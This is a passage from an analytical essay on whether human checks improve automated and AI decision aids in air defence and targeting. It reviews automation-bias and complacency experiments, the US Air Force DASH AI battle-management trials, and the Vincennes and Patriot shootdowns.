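Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, deliberately gave people that kind of extra knowledge. In their study for the US Army, 24 people from local schools and universities identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. Both the computer and the participants could use four cues, such as whether the aircraft was flying in a safe-passage corridor, and each cue was right 60 per cent of the time. A fifth cue, the aircraft's position relative to the hostile and friendly air bases, was right 76 per cent of the time. The computer did not use it, and participants had to learn its value from experience.

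Each participant worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified every aircraft themselves. In the override condition, the computer labelled every aircraft and the participant could reverse any label. In the screening condition, the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed, and left the rest to the participant. The screen showed six aircraft under light load and 15 under heavy load.

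The table shows how often the response followed the fifth cue when the computer's cues for an aircraft split two against two. The fifth cue was the best available guide in those cases.

| Condition | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Override | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Computer alone (calculated) | 50% | 50% |

Under light load, the three human conditions did not differ significantly. Under heavy load, screening clearly beat manual identification and probably beat override (p = 0.074). If one treats the computer's labels as coin tosses, *d* exceeded *f* in the override condition by about 43 percentage points under light load and 29 under heavy load, so participants still improved on the computer when they were busy, but by less.

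These were the computer's worst cases, though, and made up only about a third of the aircraft. The scores don't include how often participants overruled the computer when its cues agreed and it was probably right. The experiment is therefore better evidence for sending doubtful cases to a person than for having a person check every case.

Screening can help even if a heavy workload does not tire the operator. If software is 99 per cent accurate on four-fifths of tracks and 70 per cent on the rest, its overall accuracy is 93.2 per cent. If the operator from the first table reviews every track, accuracy falls to 93.1 per cent. If they review only the hard fifth, it rises to 95.2 per cent, and they do a fifth of the work. Screening relies on confidence scores that fall when the software is likely to be wrong. A good decoy could lead the software to make a mistake with high confidence, and the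 operator would never see that track.

### Facts or instructions

How the machine presents its output also affects how well people catch its mistakes. *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared two kinds of imperfect aid in a simulated air-defence task. One identified the aircraft (its status), and the other recommended what to do about it. Both helped when they were right, but a wrong recommendation did more harm than a wrong status report.

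*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, extended the comparison to trained pilots. They had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than those with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate, especially if it came as a command or the icing condition was unfamiliar.

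*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) extended the comparison to targeting. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. One form of automation only organised the relevant information, while three others offered decisions. The software was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and people were faster when it was right. At 80 per cent reliability, its errors reduced accuracy more under all three forms of decision support than under the informational one. At 60 per cent, wrong information also reduced accuracy. Giving people information instead of decisions therefore protects accuracy only if the information is reliable enough for them to reason from.

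*Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (Cummings, 2004) describes similar results for operators redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to new targets. Operators who received a computer recommendation decided faster than those whose software only narrowed down the candidates, but they were more likely to choose badly when the recommendation was wrong. A ranked answer lets a busy operator skip the comparison that would have exposed the mistake.

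All four studies support keeping the choice of action with a person if the software makes frequent errors. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about weapon release. In its partial-automation condition, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. This suggests they stayed more alert, but it does not show that they made better decisions about when to fire.

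### Routine performance and performance when the machine fails

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau runs from −1 (more automation always went with lower scores) to +1 (more automation always went with higher scores).

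| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance but left people less able to take over when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. There was only a weak trend toward lower workload with more automation, and in two experiments people felt considerably busier.

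The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not test manual performance after a complete breakdown. The direction is plausible and agrees with the studies of wrong advice, but the size is too uncertain to guide the design of a missile battery.

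Wrong advice and a breakdown are also different problems. When the screen goes blank, the crew knows the machine has failed and the question is whether they can still do the job, but when the screen labels an airliner "hostile", they first have to notice the error. A crew could be excellent at manual identification after a breakdown and still have a low *d*.

How much the trade-off matters depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose one design gives 95 per cent accuracy in routine use and 50 per cent after a breakdown, while another with less automation gives 90 and 70 per cent. The first is five points better in routine use and 20 points worse after a breakdown, so it is more accurate on average unless the machine is down more than a fifth of the time. No force would buy a machine that unreliable, so the case for the less automated design has to be that errors during a breakdown do much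 more harm than routine ones, for example because breakdowns tend to happen under attack. If those errors are 100 times as harmful, the less automated design is better once the machine is down more than about 0.25 per cent of the time, or roughly 22 hours a year.

### People paired with newer AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but it did worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This loss occurred mainly in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed signs of a gain.

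The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, working with the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In another, on classifying images of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. People who knew birds well were evidently better at telling when to trust the AI.

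These results are averages, and they are a weak guide to how a particular soldier and piece of software will perform together. Still, they make "keep a human in the loop" a poor default for accuracy when the machine is already clearly better at the task. The experiments also predate the much stronger AI models of 2025 and 2026. As software overtakes people at more tasks, more military decisions will probably resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task.

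### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been comparing people and AI in two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In DASH 2, in July 2025, seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. In one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

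That change would also have removed most of the value of a human check. The operator who catches 40 per cent of errors and spoils 3 per cent of correct answers would add about ten percentage points to the accuracy of the 70 per cent tool, but only 1.3 to that of a 90 per cent one. Operators would also have too much to check. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and at ten seconds per solution, checking one vendor's output would take an operator almost 17 hours. In practice, people would look at a handful and trust the software to have ranked the right ones first.

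The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a less enthusiastic participant, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force. Claude said that the machine produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. This resembles the fifth cue in the 1985 experiment, because an operator who has seen the weather report can easily catch the mistake. It is a good reason for a human check, but will be a much weaker one once developers add the weather to the software.

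The task in DASH 3, in September 2025, was to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan for a strike or for moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. The simulation still did not fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand.

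If those figures held in the field, a human planner would have little to correct. Even if a crew spotted every bad plan from the best tool and wrote a replacement, they would fix only about half of the 3 per cent that were bad, raising the share of good plans to roughly 98.4 per cent. They could do better by asking the tool for another plan, but the yes-or-no formula leaves out that use of human judgement.

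The gap would probably be narrower in the field. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. The participants had an hour for problems that spanned air, space and other domains, and worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The developers of the winning tool cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings into a form the tool could use. The 97 per cent figure also comes from the best of several tools, and the winner of a contest tends to do a little worse next time.

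The main gap in the evidence is the accuracy of people and software working together. DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the software, and DASH 3 compared people against the software, but neither official account gives that figure. The participants' remarks are encouraging. One lieutenant described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, but remarks like this are not enough to calculate *d* or *f*.

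The 2026 events have not filled the gap so far. In May the Air Force ran MASH, a larger version that combined software from the first three DASH events (U.S. Space Force, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). In July, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes findings on workload rather than accuracy from the most recent DASH, which ended by early September.

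Chaining tools together could strengthen the case for a human check. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 91 per cent of the time, which is below the 93 per cent break-even point. Breaking Defense notes that generating a course of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Thirteen steps at 97 per cent each would give a sound result only 67 per cent of the time. A person who reviews the final plan might be useful even if having them check each step would make the results worse, although an error from step two may be hard to recognise by step 13.

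### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of the older evidence comes from people who do not do the job. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, and only three experiments used experts. Results did not differ noticeably between students and experts, but with so few experts, a real difference would have been easy to miss.

Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argued in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that evidence from realistic settings such as nuclear control rooms did not show the expected trade-off. An air-defence crew is closer to a control-room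 crew than to a student doing a joystick task, so this evidence should lower confidence in the lumberjack effect as a guide to weapons, though it hardly shows that experienced crews are immune.

Experimenters also need errors to study, so they make their machines fail often. The targeting study used machines that were 60 or 80 per cent accurate. To improve on the 60 per cent machine, an operator must be more than one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. For the 80 per cent machine the ratio must be above four, and for a fielded system that is right 99 times in 100 it must be above 99. A human check can therefore improve on the laboratory aids more easily than on most machines that a military would trust with a weapon.

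Real crews also get less feedback than the participants in the experiment, so they have less chance to learn when their own judgement is better than the machine's. Chinnis and colleagues paid participants six cents for each aircraft they classified correctly and told them at once when they were wrong, which is how they learned the fifth cue. An operator who holds fire on a real attacker may soon find out, but one who wrongly lets a distant truck go may never hear about it. After a strike, investigators can take months to establish who was in the building, if they investigate at all.

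An enemy makes the machine's errors come in clusters. In most experiments, the errors are scattered among correct outputs, so average accuracy is a reasonable measure. But a new jamming technique or a faulty software update could make a battery mislabel most aircraft for an hour, and *a* might fall from 0.98 to 0.30. An operator who had been making the system slightly worse for months would then be very valuable, provided that they noticed the errors. Long-run accuracy is a poor measure of protection against such an event.

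Laboratory tasks can also make the human check look worse than it is, because they usually force people to either accept or reject the machine's judgment. An officer who is unsure about an aircraft can call it on the radio, ask a neighbouring battery what its radar shows or send a fighter to look. Even an officer who is poor at spotting the machine's errors from the screen alone may prevent a wrongful strike by asking for better evidence, if there is time to get it.

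## How operators come to stop checking

An officer who radios an unidentified aircraft has already begun to doubt the software's label. On most shifts the label is right, as it was the last hundred times, so nothing prompts the officer to doubt it.

### A run of correct outputs

Suppose an operator joins a battery whose software labels about one track a minute and gets 2 per cent of the labels wrong. In the first week the operator opens every track and compares its height, heading and transponder code with the schedule of civilian flights. Nearly every check confirms the label. The operator also has to answer radio calls, keep a log and report a faulty launcher, and someone will notice at once if any of these is neglected. The operator begins to skip checks, first on tracks that look routine and then on most tracks. A month later the software labels an airliner "hostile". One click would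 show the civilian code that contradicts the label, but the operator has no more reason to open this track than any other.

The operator stops checking without ever deciding to trust the machine blindly. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and a check takes 30 seconds, finding one error takes 50 checks on average, or 25 minutes. An operator who recognises only 40 per cent of the errors they look at needs 125 checks, or a little over an hour. Skipping any single check is therefore easy to justify. Twenty-five minutes of checking is well worth it to save an airliner but a long time to spend correcting the label on a track that nobody was going to shoot at, and the operator can't always tell in advance which of the two a check will achieve.

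An operator can check selectively without being complacent. One who checks one routine track in twenty, but every track the software proposes to fire on, may be dividing their time very well. Operators become complacent when they check less than the error rate and the stakes warrant, and they are badly placed to notice this. A machine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time still has a 36 per cent chance of producing 50 correct labels in a row, so such a run is weak evidence that the machine is nearly perfect.

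Operators who check less also find fewer errors. An operator who checks one label in ten will find a mistake about once in 500 labels, or roughly once a shift, even if they recognise every error they look at. The errors they miss look like correct outputs, so the machine seems to improve as they check less. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20 per cent, an operator who checked every label would find a mistake after about five labels. One who checked every tenth label would need about 50, and about nine other mistakes would have gone through by then.

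### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh produced this decline in the laboratory (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of four gauges drifted away from its normal position. Usually the software detected and corrected the fault. When it failed to, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment with 24 people.

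For some participants the software caught a constant share of the faults, either 14 or 9 out of every 16. For the others it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later period. People with the variable software were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while the rate for people with the constant software stayed low. The experimenters then switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group. Both groups had done about equally well when they practised the task by hand, so the constant group had been missing faults it was able to see.

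Whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9 every ten minutes made no significant difference to how well people found the rest. People with seven faults left to find apparently did no better than people with two. This counts against the simple idea that accuracy breeds complacency, and suggests that predictability matters more. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constancy to matter because people can form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and then stop revising that view. The subgroups had only about six people each, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of accuracy. If constancy does cause complacency, that is a problem for engineers, who try to make software perform equally well every day.

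Because failures in these experiments came unrealistically often, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested whether people would notice a single failure in a 30-minute session. Participants who were also steering and managing fuel noticed it less reliably than people monitoring the engines without automation noticed engine faults. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same decline appeared among people who only had to watch a simple visual task.

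### Missed problems and wrong advice

The gauge experiments measured only omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the figures. Eighty students each handled 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, over eight short simulated flights. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

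| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid therefore noticed about 59 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 97 per cent for people without it. (The report's discussion gives the first figure as 65 per cent, which does not match its averages.) People with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, and only one participant followed none, although instruments on the same screen would have exposed each mistake.

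Over all 100 events, the aided group did about five points better than the unaided group. It gained roughly 11 correct responses on the routine events and lost roughly six on the 12 events where the aid failed. The published abstract's statement that people without the aid outperformed those with it holds only for those 12 events. If a mistake on one of them did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a routine mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good overall.

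By the same figures, the human check added little. The aid alone was right on 88 events, and the aid and the participant together were right on fewer than 89. Participants corrected about 47 per cent of the aid's errors, but responded wrongly, or not at all, to about 6 per cent of its correct prompts. At those rates, a human check improves on the machine only if the machine is less than about 89 per cent accurate, and this aid was just below that threshold.

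### Attention and the 2010 model

Researchers had mostly studied complacency in monitoring tasks and automation bias in tasks with a decision aid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their model, features of the machine, the situation and the person determine how strongly an operator tends towards complacency. That tendency reduces the attention the operator gives to the evidence behind the machine's output. Each period in which the machine is right and nothing bad happens strengthens the tendency. When the machine fails, the reduced attention leads to an omission or a commission error. A failure that the operator notices weakens the tendency, at least for a while.

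Attention in this sense requires taking in information as well as looking at it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that making operators write a log is a poor way to keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an operator could open the airliner's track and look at the civilian code without registering that it contradicts the label, and a recording of the operator's clicks would still show a proper check.

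The evidence is less clear on where the attention goes instead. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people steered better when software took over either the gauges or the fuel, which suggests they moved their effort to the steering. But in Skitka's experiment, people with the aid missed many of the unannounced events, yet steered no better than people without it and found the work just as hard. Their attention may have gone into reading the aid's messages, or they may have made less effort.

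### Mental shortcuts and overtrust

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares two explanations for why people follow a machine that is wrong. On the mental-shortcut account, which comes from Mosier and Skitka's work, people use the machine's output to avoid the effort of looking at the evidence, even if they don't think the machine is especially good. On the overtrust account, they believe the machine is more capable than it is, perhaps because of its reputation or because it has worked well for them so far.

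Overtrust can explain why a person might look at contradictory evidence, understand it and follow the machine anyway, which the shortcut account struggles to explain. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the person follows the machine without consulting the evidence. Both terms apply only if someone with the operator's training could reasonably have reached and understood the evidence, so the errors of a crew with too many tracks to check do not count as automation bias.

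Skitka's participants fit the shortcut account better. On average they thought the aid's instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were never wrong. But those who followed the most wrong instructions also tended to hold the belief that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task, with a correlation of 0.66.

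Part of the evidence Jovchevski and colleagues use for strong bias comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. AI support improved the experts' performance overall, but in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone went wrong with the AI's advice. The two-week gap weakens this evidence, because an expert may not have remembered the earlier answer, and people's estimates of a percentage vary from day to day anyway. Some of the 38 errors could therefore be weak bias or noise.

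Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a more convincing experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Before any advice, players in a trust game judged from a partner's record how likely that partner was to cooperate. Among those who judged it very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, but 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as an expert's. These players had just seen the contrary evidence and drawn the right conclusion from it.

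Both accounts are probably right in different conditions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, early work by Skitka's group found that a belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted obedience when all the evidence was in plain view, but attention and effort mattered more when the evidence was harder to get. If a military console shows the civilian code beside the label and operators still fire on the airliner, they probably trust the software too much. If the code is two menus down, they may never have looked at it, and moving it would do more good than lecturing them about the software's limits.

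### Workload, time pressure and experience

In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected failures very efficiently when their only task was to monitor the gauges, whether or not the software's reliability was constant. This suggests that a crew member with no other duties would be a much better monitor. But Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias even in medical work with no competing task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer in scans. In such work, the check itself can be difficult. A glance is enough to confirm that a gauge is in its red zone, but confirming that a scan is clear means reading the whole scan again, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

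Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study from 2008 in which people depended on it more when time was short, and one from 2022 in which they depended on it less. In their own experiment, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger and experts gave the AI's figure more weight. One possible explanation is that hurried people do whatever is quickest. If reading the machine's answer is faster than working it out, they will rely on the machine, but if they can judge the case at a glance, they may not read its advice. An air-defence operator with 48 seconds and a screen full of radar data is more likely to rely on the machine.

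Experience doesn't have a consistent effect either. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided judgement, depended less on the AI. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and bias affect both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

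These results may differ because two kinds of experience have opposite effects. People who have read thousands of slides or identified thousands of aircraft can check a machine quickly and know what a mistake looks like. But working for thousands of hours with a machine that is nearly always right teaches people not to check it. Veteran pilots and air-defence operators usually have both kinds of experience, so years of service are a poor guide to how well an operator will catch errors.

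### Misses and false alarms

An alarm that often sounds for nothing changes operators' behaviour differently from one that often misses real events. Researchers divide dependence on an alarm into compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is used more narrowly than usual to mean carrying on with other work while it is silent.

In *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006), participants flew simulated drones, searched for targets and watched for system failures. They handled the system failures worse when an unreliable aid gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. Too many false alarms probably made people slow to act on a real one, while misses led them to keep checking the instruments themselves, which left less time for the other tasks.

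However, false alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, which might have caused the difference. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a simulated drone task. Their 68 participants used a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the other, which confirms the pattern from 2006. But trust fell by a similar amount with both aids, so a questionnaire about trust alone would not have shown that people were neglecting different things.

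Both responses are fairly sensible. An operator has good reason to act on alarms from an aid that rarely raises false ones, and to have some confidence in the silence of an aid that rarely misses anything. But a designer who moves the alarm threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In a quiet month, even software that is 98 per cent accurate can raise 20 false alarms for every real attacker, and a crew will soon learn to discount the alarms. A stricter threshold would make them more believable, but the crew would have to find more of the attackers unaided, by watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance research from around 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can keep up that kind of watching for only about half an hour.

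### Losing the skill to take over

An operator who does notice a failure still has to respond to it. In her paper on industrial plants and cockpits, Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the skills needed to do so. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust a control and when. Rarely used knowledge also becomes harder to recall. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced when they have to take over. The machine has probably failed because something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than the old manual job required.

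Skill loss of the kind Bainbridge described builds up over months or years, so a short trial of new equipment can easily miss it. In their 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate ten minutes of manual control with ten minutes in which one task was automated, and found no lasting loss when they went back to manual control.

Operators can lose track of the current situation much faster than they lose a skill. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An air-defence operator who has let the software follow the tracks does not have that time. With 48 seconds left, they have to work out which aircraft have been in the area, which of them the software has already mislabelled and whether the current one has been behaving oddly, and they can take in only a little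 of this before they must decide.

Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer decides faster than its operator and takes more into account, the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. That judgement comes from having done the work. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, a crew that has identified aircraft by hand for ten years will lose some of its skill once software takes over the task, and the recruits who replace that crew will never develop the skill unless the force makes them practise without the software.

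## Errors in operations, from Aegis and Patriot to the 2026 Iran war

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The ship was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz and was already fighting Iranian vessels. Intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

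### USS Vincennes: correct data on a poor display

The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The Navy's investigation, which Ding discusses in *Machine Failing*, found that Aegis had accurately shown the aircraft's altitude increasing, as an airliner's would after take-off. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, like a fighter starting an attack.

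The display made this mistake easy. It did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the subtraction in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. An airliner climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 250 feet in ten seconds, so the reading would go from 12,000 to 12,250, a change that is easy to miss in battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of the system. In the mid-1970s he pushed for a rate-of-change indicator, to the point of screaming at his boss, but lost the argument.

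It is still unclear why several people said "descending". They may have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was falling, for its altitude, or they may have received data on a different aircraft. The crew first knew the airliner as track 4474. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis may then have automatically changed the airliner's number to 4131, a number entered by another American ship, and assigned 4474 to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received a correct report that the Navy aircraft was descending and could have taken it to describe the airliner. Ding argues that the system should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number.

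It seems too strong to call the Vincennes shootdown a case of algorithm aversion, though people often cite it as one where the crew rejected a machine that was right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, and Kahn repeats this in the 2026 paper with Horowitz and Samotin. Ding says only that Aegis had the right altitude. If so, the crew misread the numbers rather than rejecting an identification. And if the track numbers did change, some of the crew may have trusted the machine and been misled by a correct answer.

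The official inquiries blamed human error, including "scenario fulfillment", in which a trained crew unconsciously ignores evidence that does not fit the attack it expects. Later analyses put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. These explanations are compatible, since a crew is more likely to rely on what it expects when a number is hard to interpret.

Testing had done little to prepare crews for such a decision. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a report on Aegis based on earlier interviews. It found that crews in sea tests could work out the general direction, timing and type of threat in advance. The tests therefore gave them practice at shooting down attackers, but much less at deciding whether an aircraft was an attacker.

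### Patriot: two shootdowns and a change of mode

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft, and its crews failed to catch the mistakes. On March 23, the software classified a British Tornado fighter-bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot also sends aircraft a coded query that friendly ones should answer automatically, but this check did not identify the Tornado as friendly. A British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The battery fired and killed both airmen. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, killing nobody.

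Patriot had an automatic mode (management by exception) and a semi-automatic mode (management by consent). After the loss of the Tornado, the Army switched its batteries from automatic to semi-automatic.

About ten days after the first shootdown, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Several Patriot radars close together had been following the same aircraft, and their pulses produced false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track. In such a case, the aircraft would have survived if the operator had done nothing.

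John Hawley, who wrote the 2017 CNAS essay, studied Patriot crews for decades as an Army engineering psychologist. He concluded that such a system is in effect fully automated when its crew is poorly trained. The change of mode required operators to make a decision but gave them no new skill or information for making it. Critics said Patriot training stressed rote drills over judgement. The system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust it.

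The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found a series of human and machine failures, and criticised the system's displays, software, procedures and operating philosophy. The friend-or-foe equipment had already performed poorly in training exercises, and the panel said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Its recommendations included more operator involvement and control.

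Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information for deciding whether to overrule the system. That is probably right for a crew that looks only at its own screen, because if a false track has the speed and path of a ballistic missile, the screen may show nothing that contradicts it. Giving operators more control would help only if they could also ask someone else, such as a neighbouring battery or an air controller, and get an answer within a minute.

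### Army habits, Navy habits and the software contract

Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them to argue that an organisation's rules, staffing and training can create automation bias even when the technology is much the same.

| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Most automated mode | Fires at targets that meet set criteria unless an operator stops it | The same |
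| Normal practice | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors work on identifying a track, and can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills, according to critics | A 1991 manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty |
| Fatal error | Crews accepted wrong identifications in 2003 | A crew misread correct data in 1988 |

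The comparison shows that the same level of automation can produce different kinds of crew. But it rests on very few accidents, and the two services had different jobs. Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, which leave less time for several people to discuss a track. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how that ship's crew had learned to treat Aegis.

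The same manual shows that a crew can distrust a machine without becoming cautious. It told sailors to direct as many air units as possible to an aircraft that did not answer the friend-or-foe query, but said that if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An operator following that rule could doubt the equipment and still fire on an airliner.

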